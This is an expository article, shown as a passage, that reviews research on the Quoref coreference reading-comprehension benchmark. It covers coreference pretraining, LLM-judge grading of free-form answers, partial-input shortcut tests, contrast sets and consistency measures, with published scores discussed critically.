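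Training adjusts the model to increase the total probability it gives to all the correct places. Suppose a name occurs three times and one occurrence is hidden. If the model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 to the other two places, the penalty is −log(0.7). It would be zero if the two probabilities added up to 1. The exercise assumes that a repeated noun always refers to the same thing, which is sometimes wrong but means nobody has to mark chains by hand. The exercise also leaves out pronouns, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. This is a large omission for Quoref, where most questions involve them.

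The gains shrank as the starting model improved. Each comparison below is with the same model without the extra pretraining:

| Starting model | Test F1 before | Test F1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 68.6 | 73.0 | 4.4 |
| BERT, large | 74.0 | 76.9 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa, large | 82.1 | 82.8 | 0.7 |

RoBERTa's EM rose from 75.56 to 75.80, a gain of about six questions out of 2,537. When Ye and colleagues combined their RoBERTa with TASE, F1 rose by 0.6 and EM by about one point, or about 24 questions. Differences this small could come from randomness in training.

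Even the larger gain on the base-size BERT came only partly from the coreference exercise. Ye and colleagues also trained BERT further on the same Wikipedia text without that exercise, changing only one thing: they dropped an old exercise in which BERT had to tell whether one sentence followed another. This raised F1 on the development set from 67.3 to 70.6, which is 3.3 of CorefBERT's 5.0 points. Choosing repeated nouns as the words to hide gave no further improvement (70.0). Making the model point to another occurrence of the hidden noun, instead of guessing from its whole vocabulary, brought the score to 72.3.

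Extractive question answering also requires pointing to a place in the passage, so this last step may have given the model practice at answering as well as at linking. The pointing step added only 0.3 to 1.0 points on five question-answering sets that do not focus on coreference, which supports the view that it helps with reference. But it added 2.9 points on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, which is more than the 2.3 it added on Quoref.

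Ye and colleagues also tested their models on five sets of ambiguous pronouns, where the task is only to choose the right antecedent. For RoBERTa, the extra pretraining left scores unchanged on two of the sets and raised them by 0.8 to 1.7 points on the other three, so it improved the model's coreference slightly at most.

Huang and colleagues took a more direct approach and gave the model the chains. They ran each passage through NeuralCoref, an existing coreference system trained on OntoNotes. In the sentence where Frankie loses his nerve, it finds one chain with "Frankie", "he" and two uses of "his", and another with "his employers" and "them". RoBERTa uses attention, which sets how much the representation of each word draws on every other word. Huang and colleagues put one more attention layer on top of RoBERTa and, in their best version, added a fixed amount to the attention weights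 of words that belong to chains. They intended this to make "he" draw more heavily on "Frankie".

This version reached a test F1 of 85.9, 3.1 points above RoBERTa with CorefBERT's pretraining. Two other versions, one that multiplied the weights and one that represented the chains as a network of linked words, reached 85.3 and 85.2. Huang and colleagues conclude that supplying coreference information during fine-tuning works better than supplying it during pretraining.

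Huang and colleagues' evidence for this is weak. They copied the comparison models' scores from Ye and colleagues' paper instead of training those models with their own code. On single-span questions, Segal and colleagues' plain RoBERTa had an EM of 81.4 on the development set, against 78.7 for the RoBERTa with coreference pretraining, so ordinary training choices can outweigh the effect that Huang and colleagues wanted to measure. Huang and colleagues' results table also leaves out TASE, which had already scored 86.1 without any chains. It also lacks the comparison that would settle the matter, which is the same model with the same extra layer and empty chains.

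The idea may still be sound, since the limit of two items per answer held the model back and NeuralCoref makes many mistakes, scoring below 80 on the standard measures of agreement with hand-marked chains. Huang and colleagues' published examples include some that their model got right and the earlier one got wrong. In one, Rachel makes eye contact with a woman, and the question is who sits next to that woman. The earlier model answered "Rachel", while theirs correctly answered "Henrietta". But these examples were chosen, so they show only that chains could help, and the scores do not show that they did.

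### Grading free-form answers

The models of 2019 to 2021 learned the form of Quoref's answers from its training questions, and could only return words from the passage. A large language model without such training can phrase its answer in any way. Asked about Lamb's friend, it might reply "Emily Lamb's close friend was John Motteux, a London merchant." After the scoring program deletes "a", nine words remain, and only "John" matches the reference answer, "John". Precision is 1/9, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.2, although a reader would accept the answer.

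In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They gave eight openly available models 1,051 questions from Quoref's development set and told them to reason step by step, without asking for short answers. Another language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, then judged every answer that did not match the reference exactly. It saw the question, the passage, the reference answer and the model's answer, and labelled the model's answer correct or incorrect. It was told to accept valid alternatives, such as a different way of writing a name.

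| Model | Released | EM | F1 | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2023 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 57.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 13.9 | 31.1 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2024 | 33.7 | 46.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 2024 | 45.5 | 62.3 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 53.2 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 58.6 | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 46.3 | 61.9 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 61.0 | 76.9 | 89.7 |

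Word overlap also puts the models in the wrong order. Mixtral has the second-lowest F1, half that of Llama 3.1 8B, but according to the judge its accuracy is ten percentage points higher. Mixtral presumably wrote longer answers, which F1 penalises.

This seems to conflict with *CUS-QA* (2025), a study of questions about local knowledge. On its text questions, several word-overlap measures ranked whole systems much as people did, with correlations above 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). *CUS-QA* attributes this to the many answers that were names, which leave little room for rewording. But most answers in Ho and colleagues' Quoref sample are names too (878 out of 1,051), so the difference is probably due to length, since a correct name loses most of its F1 when it appears inside a sentence. Even in *CUS-QA*, language models graded individual answers better than the word-overlap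 measures did.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) had already argued that counting shared words underestimates question-answering systems. It accepts an answer that is equivalent to the reference or improves on it, and supplies more than 23,000 human judgments of answer equivalence. Ho and colleagues report that a grader from this work, a version of BERT trained to compare answers, agreed with people better than EM or F1 did. Large language models now grade answers this way without special training.

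Ho and colleagues checked their judges against answers they had labelled by hand. Across the four benchmarks, the average correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the Qwen judge. The Qwen judge's correlation was 0.86 on names and lowest, at 0.35, on questions about people's jobs, where the reference often lists several jobs and the judge accepted answers with too many or too few. These figures pool Quoref with the other benchmarks, and one person labelled each answer, so they are only a rough guide to how well the judge works on Quoref.

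Ho and colleagues also discarded 39 of the 200 questions they had sampled for hand-labelling, 50 from each benchmark, because the reference answer was wrong. They do not say how many of the 39 came from Quoref. A model that answers such a question correctly loses the point under word overlap, and probably under a judge that relies on the reference.

The score also depends on which model judges the answers. Ho and colleagues had three models judge the same Quoref answers from Mistral 7B. Qwen judged 57.9% of them correct, a newer Mistral model 65.6%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 80.5%. The judges differed much less on answers from the strongest answering model, Llama 3.1 70B, with scores from 89.7% to 93.8%. Qwen's judgments agreed best with people's, so its lower figures are probably the most accurate.

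A model may also grade its own answers too leniently. Ho and colleagues found little of this overall, but there were exceptions. In one, the model had to give the last name of the person who is friends with Cap'n Billau. Qwen 2 7B answered "Billau" and, as judge, marked this correct, while the six other judges rejected it. The mistake resembles answering "Emily" to the question about Lamb's friend, so a weak judge can miss the kind of error that a coreference test should catch.

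The judges agreed with people slightly better when they were not given the passage. For Qwen, the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.91. Leaving out the passage works when the answers are names or numbers, since a judge can accept "John Motteux" for "John" without it. But a judge would need the passage for the two drug dealers, because only the passage shows that "two men" refers to them.

All eight models are old as of late 2026, and their scores can't be compared directly with those of the fine-tuned models. Ho and colleagues used about 40% of the development set and left out questions about dates and years, whereas TASE's 86.1 is an F1 on the full test set. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 of 76.9 is lower than RoBERTa's, but the judge accepted 89.7% of Llama's answers, and nobody ran the judge on RoBERTa's. The human estimate of 93.4 is also a word-overlap score, so it can't be used as an upper limit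 for the judge's scores.

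## Finding questions that can be answered without coreference

Dasigi and colleagues judged by hand that 22 of 100 sampled questions could be answered without resolving a reference. But people who judge questions one at a time can miss patterns that a model learns from thousands of them, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Someone reading a single question about Frankie, the hired killer, would not notice how often the answer to a Quoref question is the hero of the film. Auditors therefore look for such patterns by removing something a reader should need, training a model on what remains, and counting the questions it still answers correctly.

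### Models that never see the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether models could answer questions from five reading benchmarks without the full input. Their passage-only version kept each passage and its answer but replaced the question with a randomly chosen one, so the question carried no information. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of computer-generated reading exercises, the model still got more than half the answers right. SQuAD was much harder to answer without the real question, and QANet's F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8.

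Dasigi and colleagues ran the same check on Quoref by training BERT and XLNet with empty questions. BERT reached a test F1 of 29.3 and XLNet 28.2. BERT's exact-match score was 21.3, which is slightly more than one correct answer per paragraph, since the test set has about 5.3 questions per paragraph. Without the question, a model has to give the same answer to every question about a paragraph, and BERT almost always answered with the most frequent entity.

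Dasigi and colleagues took the relatively low score as a sign that a large majority of the questions need coreference, but it shows only that a model needs to see the question. By their reasoning, SQuAD would be the better test of coreference, because its passage-only score was even lower, although that score came from a weaker model. Yet Min and colleagues found that one sentence was enough to answer 92% of the answerable SQuAD questions they read.

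### The main entity

Most Wikipedia articles have one subject, and many film plots follow one protagonist. Dasigi and colleagues therefore checked how often the right answer was the paragraph's main entity, meaning the entity mentioned first or most often. On the development set, the main entity was the answer to 51% of the questions that BERT answered correctly and 12% of those it got wrong.

An auditor would rather know how often BERT succeeds when the main entity is the answer and when it isn't, which we can calculate from the published figures. BERT's EM on the development set was 58.4, so it got 584 of every 1,000 questions right. The main entity was the answer to 298 of those 584 (51%) and to 50 of the 416 it got wrong (12%). BERT therefore got 86% of the main-entity questions right (298 of 348) and 44% of the others (286 of 652).

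| Model | EM, all questions | EM, answer is the main entity | EM, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.4 | 86 | 44 |
| XLNet | 64.5 | 89 | 52 |

XLNet's published shares are 48% and 11%, and the same calculation gives 349 main-entity questions per 1,000. This total agrees with the other model's, as expected, since both models answered the same questions.

In their conference poster, Dasigi and colleagues split XLNet's results in the same way and state that the model exploits answers being main entities. The calculation confirms a large gap, but the gap has other possible causes. About 91 of every 1,000 development questions have answers with several spans, and BERT could return only one span. If none of those answers counted as main entities, BERT's accuracy on the other questions without main-entity answers was 51%, not 44%. Questions about the protagonist may also be easier even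 for a model that doesn't exploit this pattern, because a text names its protagonist often and the name is therefore more likely to be near the relevant fact. Human readers probably do better on such questions too.

A model that always returned the main entity would have got none of the other 652 questions right, but BERT got 286. BERT most likely favoured the protagonist when it was unsure. This tendency is enough to answer the question about who has until New Year's Eve to perform a hit, because a model can correctly return "Frankie" without working out whom the supervisor is talking to.

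Dasigi and colleagues also checked 100 development questions by hand to see whether the answer was the entity nearest to the fact in question. The nearest entity was the answer to 17% of the questions XLNet got right and 4% of those it got wrong (17% and 6% for BERT). They conclude in the poster that XLNet also exploits closeness. If the models did about as well on this sample as on the whole set, the nearest entity was the answer to only about 12 of the 100 questions, too few to settle much.

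### Five tests for shortcuts

Wu and colleagues ran five tests on Quoref's development set, each aimed at one shortcut:

- **Random name.** Software found the people's names in the passage and picked one at random. It was the right answer to 9.4% of the questions.
- **Question word only.** They trained a model on questions cut down to words such as "who" or "where". It answered 23.0% correctly.
- **No question.** A model trained on the passages alone answered 21.5% correctly, close to the passage-only result of Dasigi and colleagues.
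- **Most similar sentence.** Software compared the meaning of the question with that of every sentence in the passage. The most similar sentence contained the answer to 28.7% of the questions.
- **That sentence alone.** They trained a model on only the most similar sentence of each passage, leaving out questions whose answer was not in it. The model answered 50.7% correctly.

The shares add up to 133%, so the tests flag many of the same questions. The model answered only 1.5% more questions correctly when it saw the question word than when it saw no question, probably because most Quoref answers are people's names, so "who" adds little to what a model would already guess.

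The no-question share is almost the same as the 22% that Dasigi and colleagues found by hand, but the two figures cover different questions. The hand count includes "Which city was bombed?" because the paragraph mentions only Bristol, but a model needs the words "Which city" to know that the answer is a city. Conversely, a model can answer the question about Frankie's deadline without seeing it, by naming the protagonist, while a careful reader has to resolve "him".

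Quoref's 28.7% compares well with the result for SQuAD. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on SQuAD, in which the most similar sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of the questions. That test measured similarity by counting shared words, and SQuAD's passages average only about five sentences, so chance alone would find the answer more often. The difference is still large enough to suggest that Quoref's instructions and its adversary model removed most of the questions that restate a sentence.

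The 50.7% figure is the one most likely to mislead. Wu and colleagues changed only the training data, and the model still read the whole passage when tested. That is how it could get more than 28.7% right, even though only 28.7% of the answers are in the most similar sentence. The figure is therefore the share of Quoref questions answered by a model whose Quoref training never required it to link one sentence to another, not the share that one sentence can answer.

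That model may have been able to make such links anyway. For the tests that involved training, Wu and colleagues used TASE, which is built on RoBERTa, a model pretrained on a great deal of ordinary text. They list coreference learned during pretraining as one possible reason for high scores on Quoref. Training on single sentences would not erase that knowledge.

A question that can be answered from one sentence may still require following a reference, because the sentence itself can contain one. In the sentence where Frankie wants to quit the job, a reader has to link "he" to "Frankie", however easy that link is.

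### Whether the flagged questions were easier

A model that relies on a shortcut should do better on questions where the shortcut works. Wu and colleagues checked this for TASE trained normally on whole passages. Its F1 on the development set was 81.7 when the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer, and 84.9 when it did not. They found this surprising and suggested that the second group of questions might contain other shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that TASE did not rely much on similarity between the question and the sentence with the answer.

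The ordinary TASE scored 94.8 on the questions that the sentence-trained model got right and 73.0 on the rest. Part of this gap comes from the way the questions were sorted, since any question that one version of TASE gets right is probably easy for another version. The score of 73.0 is more informative because the sentence-trained model missed all of those questions, so training on whole passages helped TASE. It could have given TASE practice in linking sentences, or taught it shortcuts that only show up across a whole passage.

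### Comparing Quoref with CoNLL-2012

A share such as 50.7% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because questions about ordinary references might be just as easy. Wu and colleagues therefore turned CoNLL-2012, a collection of texts with hand-marked coreference chains, into question-answering data and ran the same tests on it.

They started from sentences that contain an anaphor, such as "She was at Huntingdon because she needed care." BART, a language model that generates text, turned this into "who was at huntingdon because she needed care?" The expected answer is the closest earlier mention that is not a pronoun, "My mother". In another version, they kept the original sentence instead of a question and marked the anaphor that the model had to resolve. Both versions leave out cases where the anaphor and the answer have the same wording.

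| Test | Quoref (%) | CoNLL-2012, generated questions (%) | CoNLL-2012, original sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random name | 9.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Question word only | 23.0 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| No question | 21.5 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| Answer in the most similar sentence | 28.7 | 21.4 | 35.3 |
| Trained on that sentence alone | 50.7 | 9.9 | 21.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the generated questions that Quoref does not reflect the difficulty of naturally occurring coreference, and that a high score on it doesn't show skill at resolving references. The results for the original sentences differ on the last two tests, although Wu and colleagues describe them as similar. The share of answers in the most similar sentence is higher for the original sentences than for Quoref, and the share for the sentence-trained model is twice that for the generated questions. The texts and chains are the same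 in both versions, so the results depend a good deal on how the questions are phrased.

The comparison may also be unfair because Wu and colleagues call the converted questions noisy, and no model can answer a badly formed question. Noise therefore lowers the share for every shortcut, including those that the data really contain. Comparing each share with a normally trained model's score on the same questions would correct for this. On Quoref, the 50.7% can be compared with an F1 of 84 for ordinary TASE. Wu and colleagues don't report such a score for the converted CoNLL-2012 questions, so 9.9% could be a small part of what a model can do or most of it.

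The expected answers can also be too narrow. One passage mentions "Bill Clinton" and then "Mr. Clinton", and the generated question asks who says he will come to Washington. The expected answer is "Bill Clinton", so exact match would mark "Mr. Clinton" wrong, even though it refers to the same man and is closer to the pronoun.

The texts also differ from Wikipedia articles. They include news reports, telephone conversations and passages from the Bible, and some of the answers are phrases such as "a large chain" or "an Italian entrepreneur". A randomly chosen name will seldom be the right answer for these texts, even when the references are easy to resolve.

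The results still support a weaker claim, that questions about coreference can be harder for a sentence-trained model than Quoref's are, because the model did far worse on both versions than on Quoref. The comparison can't show how much harder natural references would be.

### Questions that begin "What is the name"

The example questions that Quoref's creators showed to crowdworkers influenced the questions the workers wrote. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the instructions for 14 benchmarks with the resulting questions. Of the 11 examples in Quoref's instructions, four (36%) began with "What is the name" or a close variant such as "What is the first name". The pattern was more common in the workers' questions, appearing in 57% of the training set and 60% of the development set.

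To check that the examples were the cause, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write coreference questions from Quoref's instructions, with or without the examples. Among students who saw the examples, 32% of the questions began with "What is the name", compared with 8% among those who did not. The survey was tiny, with at most 50 questions in each group, but the difference is in the expected direction.

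The examples are probably not the whole explanation, since Quoref's workers used the opening about twice as often as the students who had seen the examples. Film plots have many named characters, and asking for a first name avoids the problem of several correct wordings, so workers had good reason to use this opening.

Parmar and colleagues then tested T5 and BART, two language models that write out their answers, on questions with and without the opening. They trained each model once on all of Quoref's training questions and once on only those with the opening.

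| Model | Training questions | F1, "What is the name" questions | F1, other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | All | 86.7 | 73.1 | 13.6 |
| T5-large | All | 92.1 | 81.1 | 11.0 |
| BART-base | All | 80.5 | 61.2 | 19.3 |
| BART-large | All | 87.8 | 73.4 | 14.4 |
| T5-base | "What is the name" only | 85.9 | 66.0 | 19.9 |
| T5-large | "What is the name" only | 92.1 | 81.1 | 11.0 |
| BART-base | "What is the name" only | 78.8 | 45.8 | 33.0 |
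| BART-large | "What is the name" only | 87.0 | 58.6 | 28.4 |

The figures for T5-large are identical in both settings. Every other model did worse on the other questions after the narrower training, so one pair of the T5-large figures is probably a copying error, and the model is best left out of the comparison between settings.

The gaps after training on all questions don't prove that the models exploited the opening, which reveals only that the answer is a name. The gaps could also arise because names are short and easy to highlight and score, while some of the other questions have several answers or are answered by a phrase such as "kills herself by overdose".

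Training BART-base only on questions that open with "What is the name" gives better evidence. Its score fell by 15.4 points on other questions but by only 1.7 on questions with that opening. It had 43% fewer training questions, but a shortage of examples alone should have lowered both scores. A general skill at following references would have carried over to questions with different wording, but much of what the model learned evidently did not.

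The mix of questions also affects the overall score. With 60% of the questions opening this way, T5-base's F1 works out at about 81. If the share were 8%, as it was for the students who saw no examples, and the model's score on each kind of question stayed the same, its F1 would be about 74, even though its ability to resolve references was the same.

Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a growing and varied pool of questions, and checking for repeated wording during collection. *Competency Problems* (2021), a paper on shortcuts in language data, suggests giving workers less text to imitate, and mentions using images as prompts or asking workers to include randomly chosen words.

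### Showing that a model used the shortcut

These tests show that the data contains a shortcut, but not whether a model trained on complete passages and questions uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference. The task is to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Workers wrote the second sentences, and their wording often reveals the label. On SNLI, a standard dataset, RoBERTa got 70% right when it saw only the second sentence and 91% when it saw both.

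Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a model had answered correctly from the second sentence alone and rewrote the first sentence so that the right label changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would keep its old answer and be wrong every time. On the SNLI examples, RoBERTa trained on both sentences got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% for the sixth, where the second sentence had been neutral and now followed from the first. The model had therefore learned to use the first sentence in most cases, even though it could have done fairly well in training without it. Srikanth and Rudinger argue that success on part of the input is only a warning sign.

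Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that whether models use the whole input depends on the dataset. They replaced part of each example with the same part of a random other example. Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, so a model that reads the passage should switch to "no answer" when given the wrong passage. All 12 of their fine-tuned models did so at least 97% of the time, although the questions alone contained strong cues. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the models changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time.

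This result is weaker evidence that the questions test coreference than it seems. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, a random passage shares few words with the question, so a model that only matches words would pass. Swapping the Sandringham passage for one about polo would show whether a model uses the passage, but not whether it links "his" to "John Motteux".

A more precise version of this test changes one cue without changing the right answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, does this by editing the record of the work to move one cue while leaving the actual error where it was. Any change in the model's answer must then come from the cue. On the Motteux passage, a tester could mention Henley by name several more times without changing who Lamb's friend was. If a model then switched its answer from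 "John" to "Henry", that would show it was relying on how often each name appeared.

### What a failed shortcut test leaves open

A benchmark can be flawed even when a shortcut test finds little. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each of the two sentences in SNLI examples, so that the two words together gave away the label. If the first sentence contained A, for instance, B in the second meant that the second sentence followed from the first, F meant that it contradicted the first, and D meant neither. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so a model that saw only one sentence learned nothing from its code word, but a model that saw both could score 100% from the code words alone.

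Real data contain milder cases. BERT got 70.1% of SNLI right from the second sentence alone. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the first sentence, it got 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to need the whole input. In one of these, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". People in SNLI's photographs tend to smile at cameras, so the model correctly guessed a contradiction.

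Quoref could easily contain cues of this kind. The plot about Anna and Declan has two leading characters, so a model asked who retrieves Anna's bag can answer correctly by returning the one the question doesn't name, without using the sentence about the bag. This rule requires the passage to identify the two characters and the question to rule one out, so a model given only the passage or only the question can't apply it. None of Wu and colleagues' five tests checks for this rule.

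Adding more tests doesn't remove the problem. Feng and colleagues argue that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

### Large language models as test-takers

Large language models don't need training on a benchmark, so an auditor usually gives them part of the input and checks how well they answer. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long online discussions, includes several such probes. In one, 18 models answered without seeing the multiple-choice options, and their accuracy fell by 7.6 points while their ranking stayed almost exactly the same. *LongSocialBench* concludes that a model can't solve the benchmark from the options, the wording of the questions or familiarity with the topic. Such probes are good practice, but they cover only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test.

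A model's success on partial input has also become harder to interpret. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models that write out their reasoning before answering did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions when they saw only the options. Some used poor shortcuts, such as picking the option that didn't resemble the others, but some inferred the missing question and then answered it, which takes skill.

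The same difficulty affects the most direct test of whether questions need coreference, which is to delete the pronouns, as Sugawara and colleagues proposed in 2019. They tried this on ten benchmarks, not including Quoref, and a fine-tuned BERT's scores fell by only about 0.9% on average. Most questions that BERT could answer evidently did not depend on the pronouns. But the method leaves a placeholder where each pronoun had been. If "his" is deleted from "the third son of his close friend, Emily Lamb", a capable reader can still tell that Lamb is probably Motteux's friend, because he is the one leaving the estate. A strong model that still answers "John" may have worked out the reference without the pronoun.

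## Retesting with new questions and edited passages

A tester can make small edits that change the correct answer, rather than deleting words. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose doing this with contrast sets, each made up of a test question and slightly edited versions of it that usually have different correct answers.

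Their Quoref example comes from the plot of a spy film about a secret agent, Matt Helm. The original passage reads "His assignment is to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets". The question is "Who is armed with spy gadgets?" and the answer is Matt Helm. In the edited version, Helm has to stop Tung-Tze "even though he is armed with spy gadgets". The answer to the same question is now Tung-Tze, because only an opponent's gadgets would make the assignment harder.

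A model that always picks the main character answers "Matt Helm" for both versions, and one that picks the name nearest to the gadgets answers "Tung-Tze" for both. Each gets one version right, so a test with only the original question would make the first model look competent. Gardner and colleagues keep the edits small so that the original cues remain and a model that relies on them repeats its old answer.

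The example is imperfect because "armed" comes right after Tung-Tze's name, so the original sentence alone could also mean that he has the gadgets. The full plot summary removes the doubt by listing one of Helm's allies alongside the gadgets.

### Who writes the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the researchers who built a benchmark write its contrast sets. These researchers know best what the questions should test, and they would find it hard to explain this to crowdworkers. Four of Quoref's five creators took part in the project. Software could write the edits faster, but it would already have to resolve the references to move the answer reliably from Helm to Tung-Tze.

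Quoref's crowdworkers had to write questions that a BERT model answered incorrectly. The contrast-set writers worked without a model. Gardner and colleagues wanted the edits to represent the task rather than the weaknesses of one model. They consider it acceptable to try a model on a few early edits to learn which kinds are worth the effort, but not to look at its answers while writing the rest.

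This avoids the unfairness of testing a model on questions chosen because it failed them, but knowledge of how models fail can still influence the edits. By 2020, researchers had published analyses of model failures on Quoref, including their tendency to choose the main entity. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that edits written after a benchmark's release may reflect what existing models get wrong, and they recommend publishing contrast sets with new benchmarks.

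### The edits to Quoref

Four researchers spent about 35 hours on 700 edited questions, or three minutes each. The edits belong to 415 sets, which contain 2.7 questions on average, counting the original. The paper's appendix lists four ways of editing:

- Ask for a property of the entity instead of its name. A question about who hides their identity becomes a question about that person's nationality.
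- Add a step, so that the question asks for the name of the person's father instead of the person's own name.
- Insert sentences between a mention and its antecedent.
- Replace the antecedent with a less frequent name of the same type.

Inserting sentences and replacing names both affect the coreference chain directly. Asking for a nationality or a father doesn't change the chain but requires the model to find another fact, so a model can resolve the reference correctly and still answer wrongly. The Helm edit, which moves a reference from one character to another, is the most direct test of coreference among these examples, but it doesn't fit any of the four descriptions.

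Gardner and colleagues reported separate scores for each kind of edit to DROP, the benchmark with counting and arithmetic questions, but not for Quoref. Their model's F1 on DROP ranged from 47.3 on edits that reordered events to 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step. Without a similar breakdown for Quoref, the published results don't show how much of a model's decline in score came from changed references and how much from longer questions.

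### Scores on the edited questions

Gardner and colleagues tested XLNet, the best model from the original Quoref paper. To check that the edits had not made the questions too hard, they also answered at least 100 test questions and one edited version of each. Nobody answered questions they had written. Wu and colleagues later used the same 700 edits to test two stronger models, a large RoBERTa that returns a single span and TASE, which can return several.

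| Who answered | F1, original test questions | F1, edited questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 |
| RoBERTa | 79.7 | 70.0 | 9.7 |
| TASE | 84.7 | 73.4 | 11.3 |
| Researchers | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 |

Gardner and colleagues describe human performance on the two kinds of question as comparable, which is generous for Quoref. People's scores fell by 6.8 points, the most on any of the four benchmarks where they were tested, and their shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled, from 4.8 to 11.6 points. These figures could be off by several points because the sample was perhaps 100 questions. Still, some of XLNet's fall probably reflects harder questions rather than a reliance on shortcuts.

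TASE scored 18 points higher than XLNet on the edited questions and 14 points higher on the originals, so its progress on Quoref did not come only from fitting the original test questions more closely.

### How to compute consistency

Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model answers every version correctly, including the original. For Quoref, Gardner and colleagues count an answer as correct if its F1 is above 0.8, so a set whose three answers score 1, 1 and 0.67 fails even though the average is 0.89. The threshold is strict for short answers. If the reference is "Matt Helm", the whole set fails if the model answers "Helm", which scores 0.67, or adds one extra word to the full name, which scores exactly 0.8.

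XLNet's consistency was 29.9%, or about 124 of the 415 sets. This is much lower than its F1 of 55.4 on the edited questions, but any model that makes mistakes will score low when it has to get every question in a set right. If XLNet's F1 scores were its chances of getting each question right, and its errors fell at random, it would get all of an average set (one original and 1.7 edited questions) right with a probability of 0.705 × 0.554^1.7, or about 26%. The calculation is rough, partly because the sets vary in size, but the result is close to the actual figure. The 29.9% therefore adds little to the two F1 scores.

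Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turn this idea into a measure called relative consistency. It is the chance that a model with the same number of right answers, placed at random, would be no more consistent than the model being tested. Suppose a test has two pairs of questions and a model answers two of the four questions correctly. Those two right answers can be arranged in six ways, two with both in the same pair and four with one in each pair. If the model has one right answer in each pair, four of the six arrangements are no more consistent, so its relative consistency is 67%. If both are in the same pair, its relative consistency is 100%.

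Higher consistency can therefore go with lower relative consistency. In one of their examples, with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of only 37.1%. The second model is more useful, but it gets both items in a pair right less often than chance would usually produce at that accuracy.

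Johnson and Marasović left Quoref out of their reanalysis because its sets differ in size, but another of their cases shows a strong sign of a shortcut. A program that analyses sentence structure had to decide whether a phrase belonged to a verb or a noun. In "demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase goes with "demanded", whereas in "demanded talks with local US commanders" it goes with "talks". The program got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right. Random errors would have given a consistency of about 30%, but it was 17.3%, and relative consistency was near zero. Gardner and colleagues explain that the program had a fixed preference for one of the two words and mostly ignored the rest of the phrase.

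XLNet's result on Quoref doesn't have this pattern, but XLNet may still have used shortcuts, because the calculation treats all questions as equally difficult. If some passages are harder than others, a model will tend to get all the questions in a set right or all of them wrong. This raises consistency and could hide a tendency to repeat the old answer after an edit.

### Why passing proves less than failing

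If a model answers the original Helm question correctly and the edited one wrongly, it did not have a reliable way of working out who has the gadgets. If it answers both correctly, it may still be following a rule that happens to fit both versions, such as returning the nearest name when a pronoun precedes the fact and the main character otherwise. This rule gives "Matt Helm" for the original and "Tung-Tze" for the edited version. A third version, in which stopping Tung-Tze should be easy "because he is armed with spy gadgets", would detect this rule, because the correct answer is Helm but the rule gives "Tung-Tze".

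Adding versions to a set can lower a model's consistency but never raise it, and nobody can write every possible version. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper bound on how well a model's answers match the right ones around a given question. They write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that the sets can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out. A failure also doesn't identify one particular weakness, because on Quoref it can come from the added question about a father or from one extra word in the answer.

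The gap persisted in later models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) retested contrast sets with Flan-T5-11B, a Google model trained partly on Quoref's training questions, giving it instructions and eight worked examples. Its consistency on Quoref was much higher than XLNet's but still low, and well below its score on the original questions. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first did not raise its consistency on any benchmark. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, and today's leading models are far stronger, so the result mainly shows that higher scores on original questions don't guarantee equal gains in consistency. On DROP, Flan-T5 beat the 2020 model's ordinary score without a comparable gain in consistency.

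### New questions for the same passages

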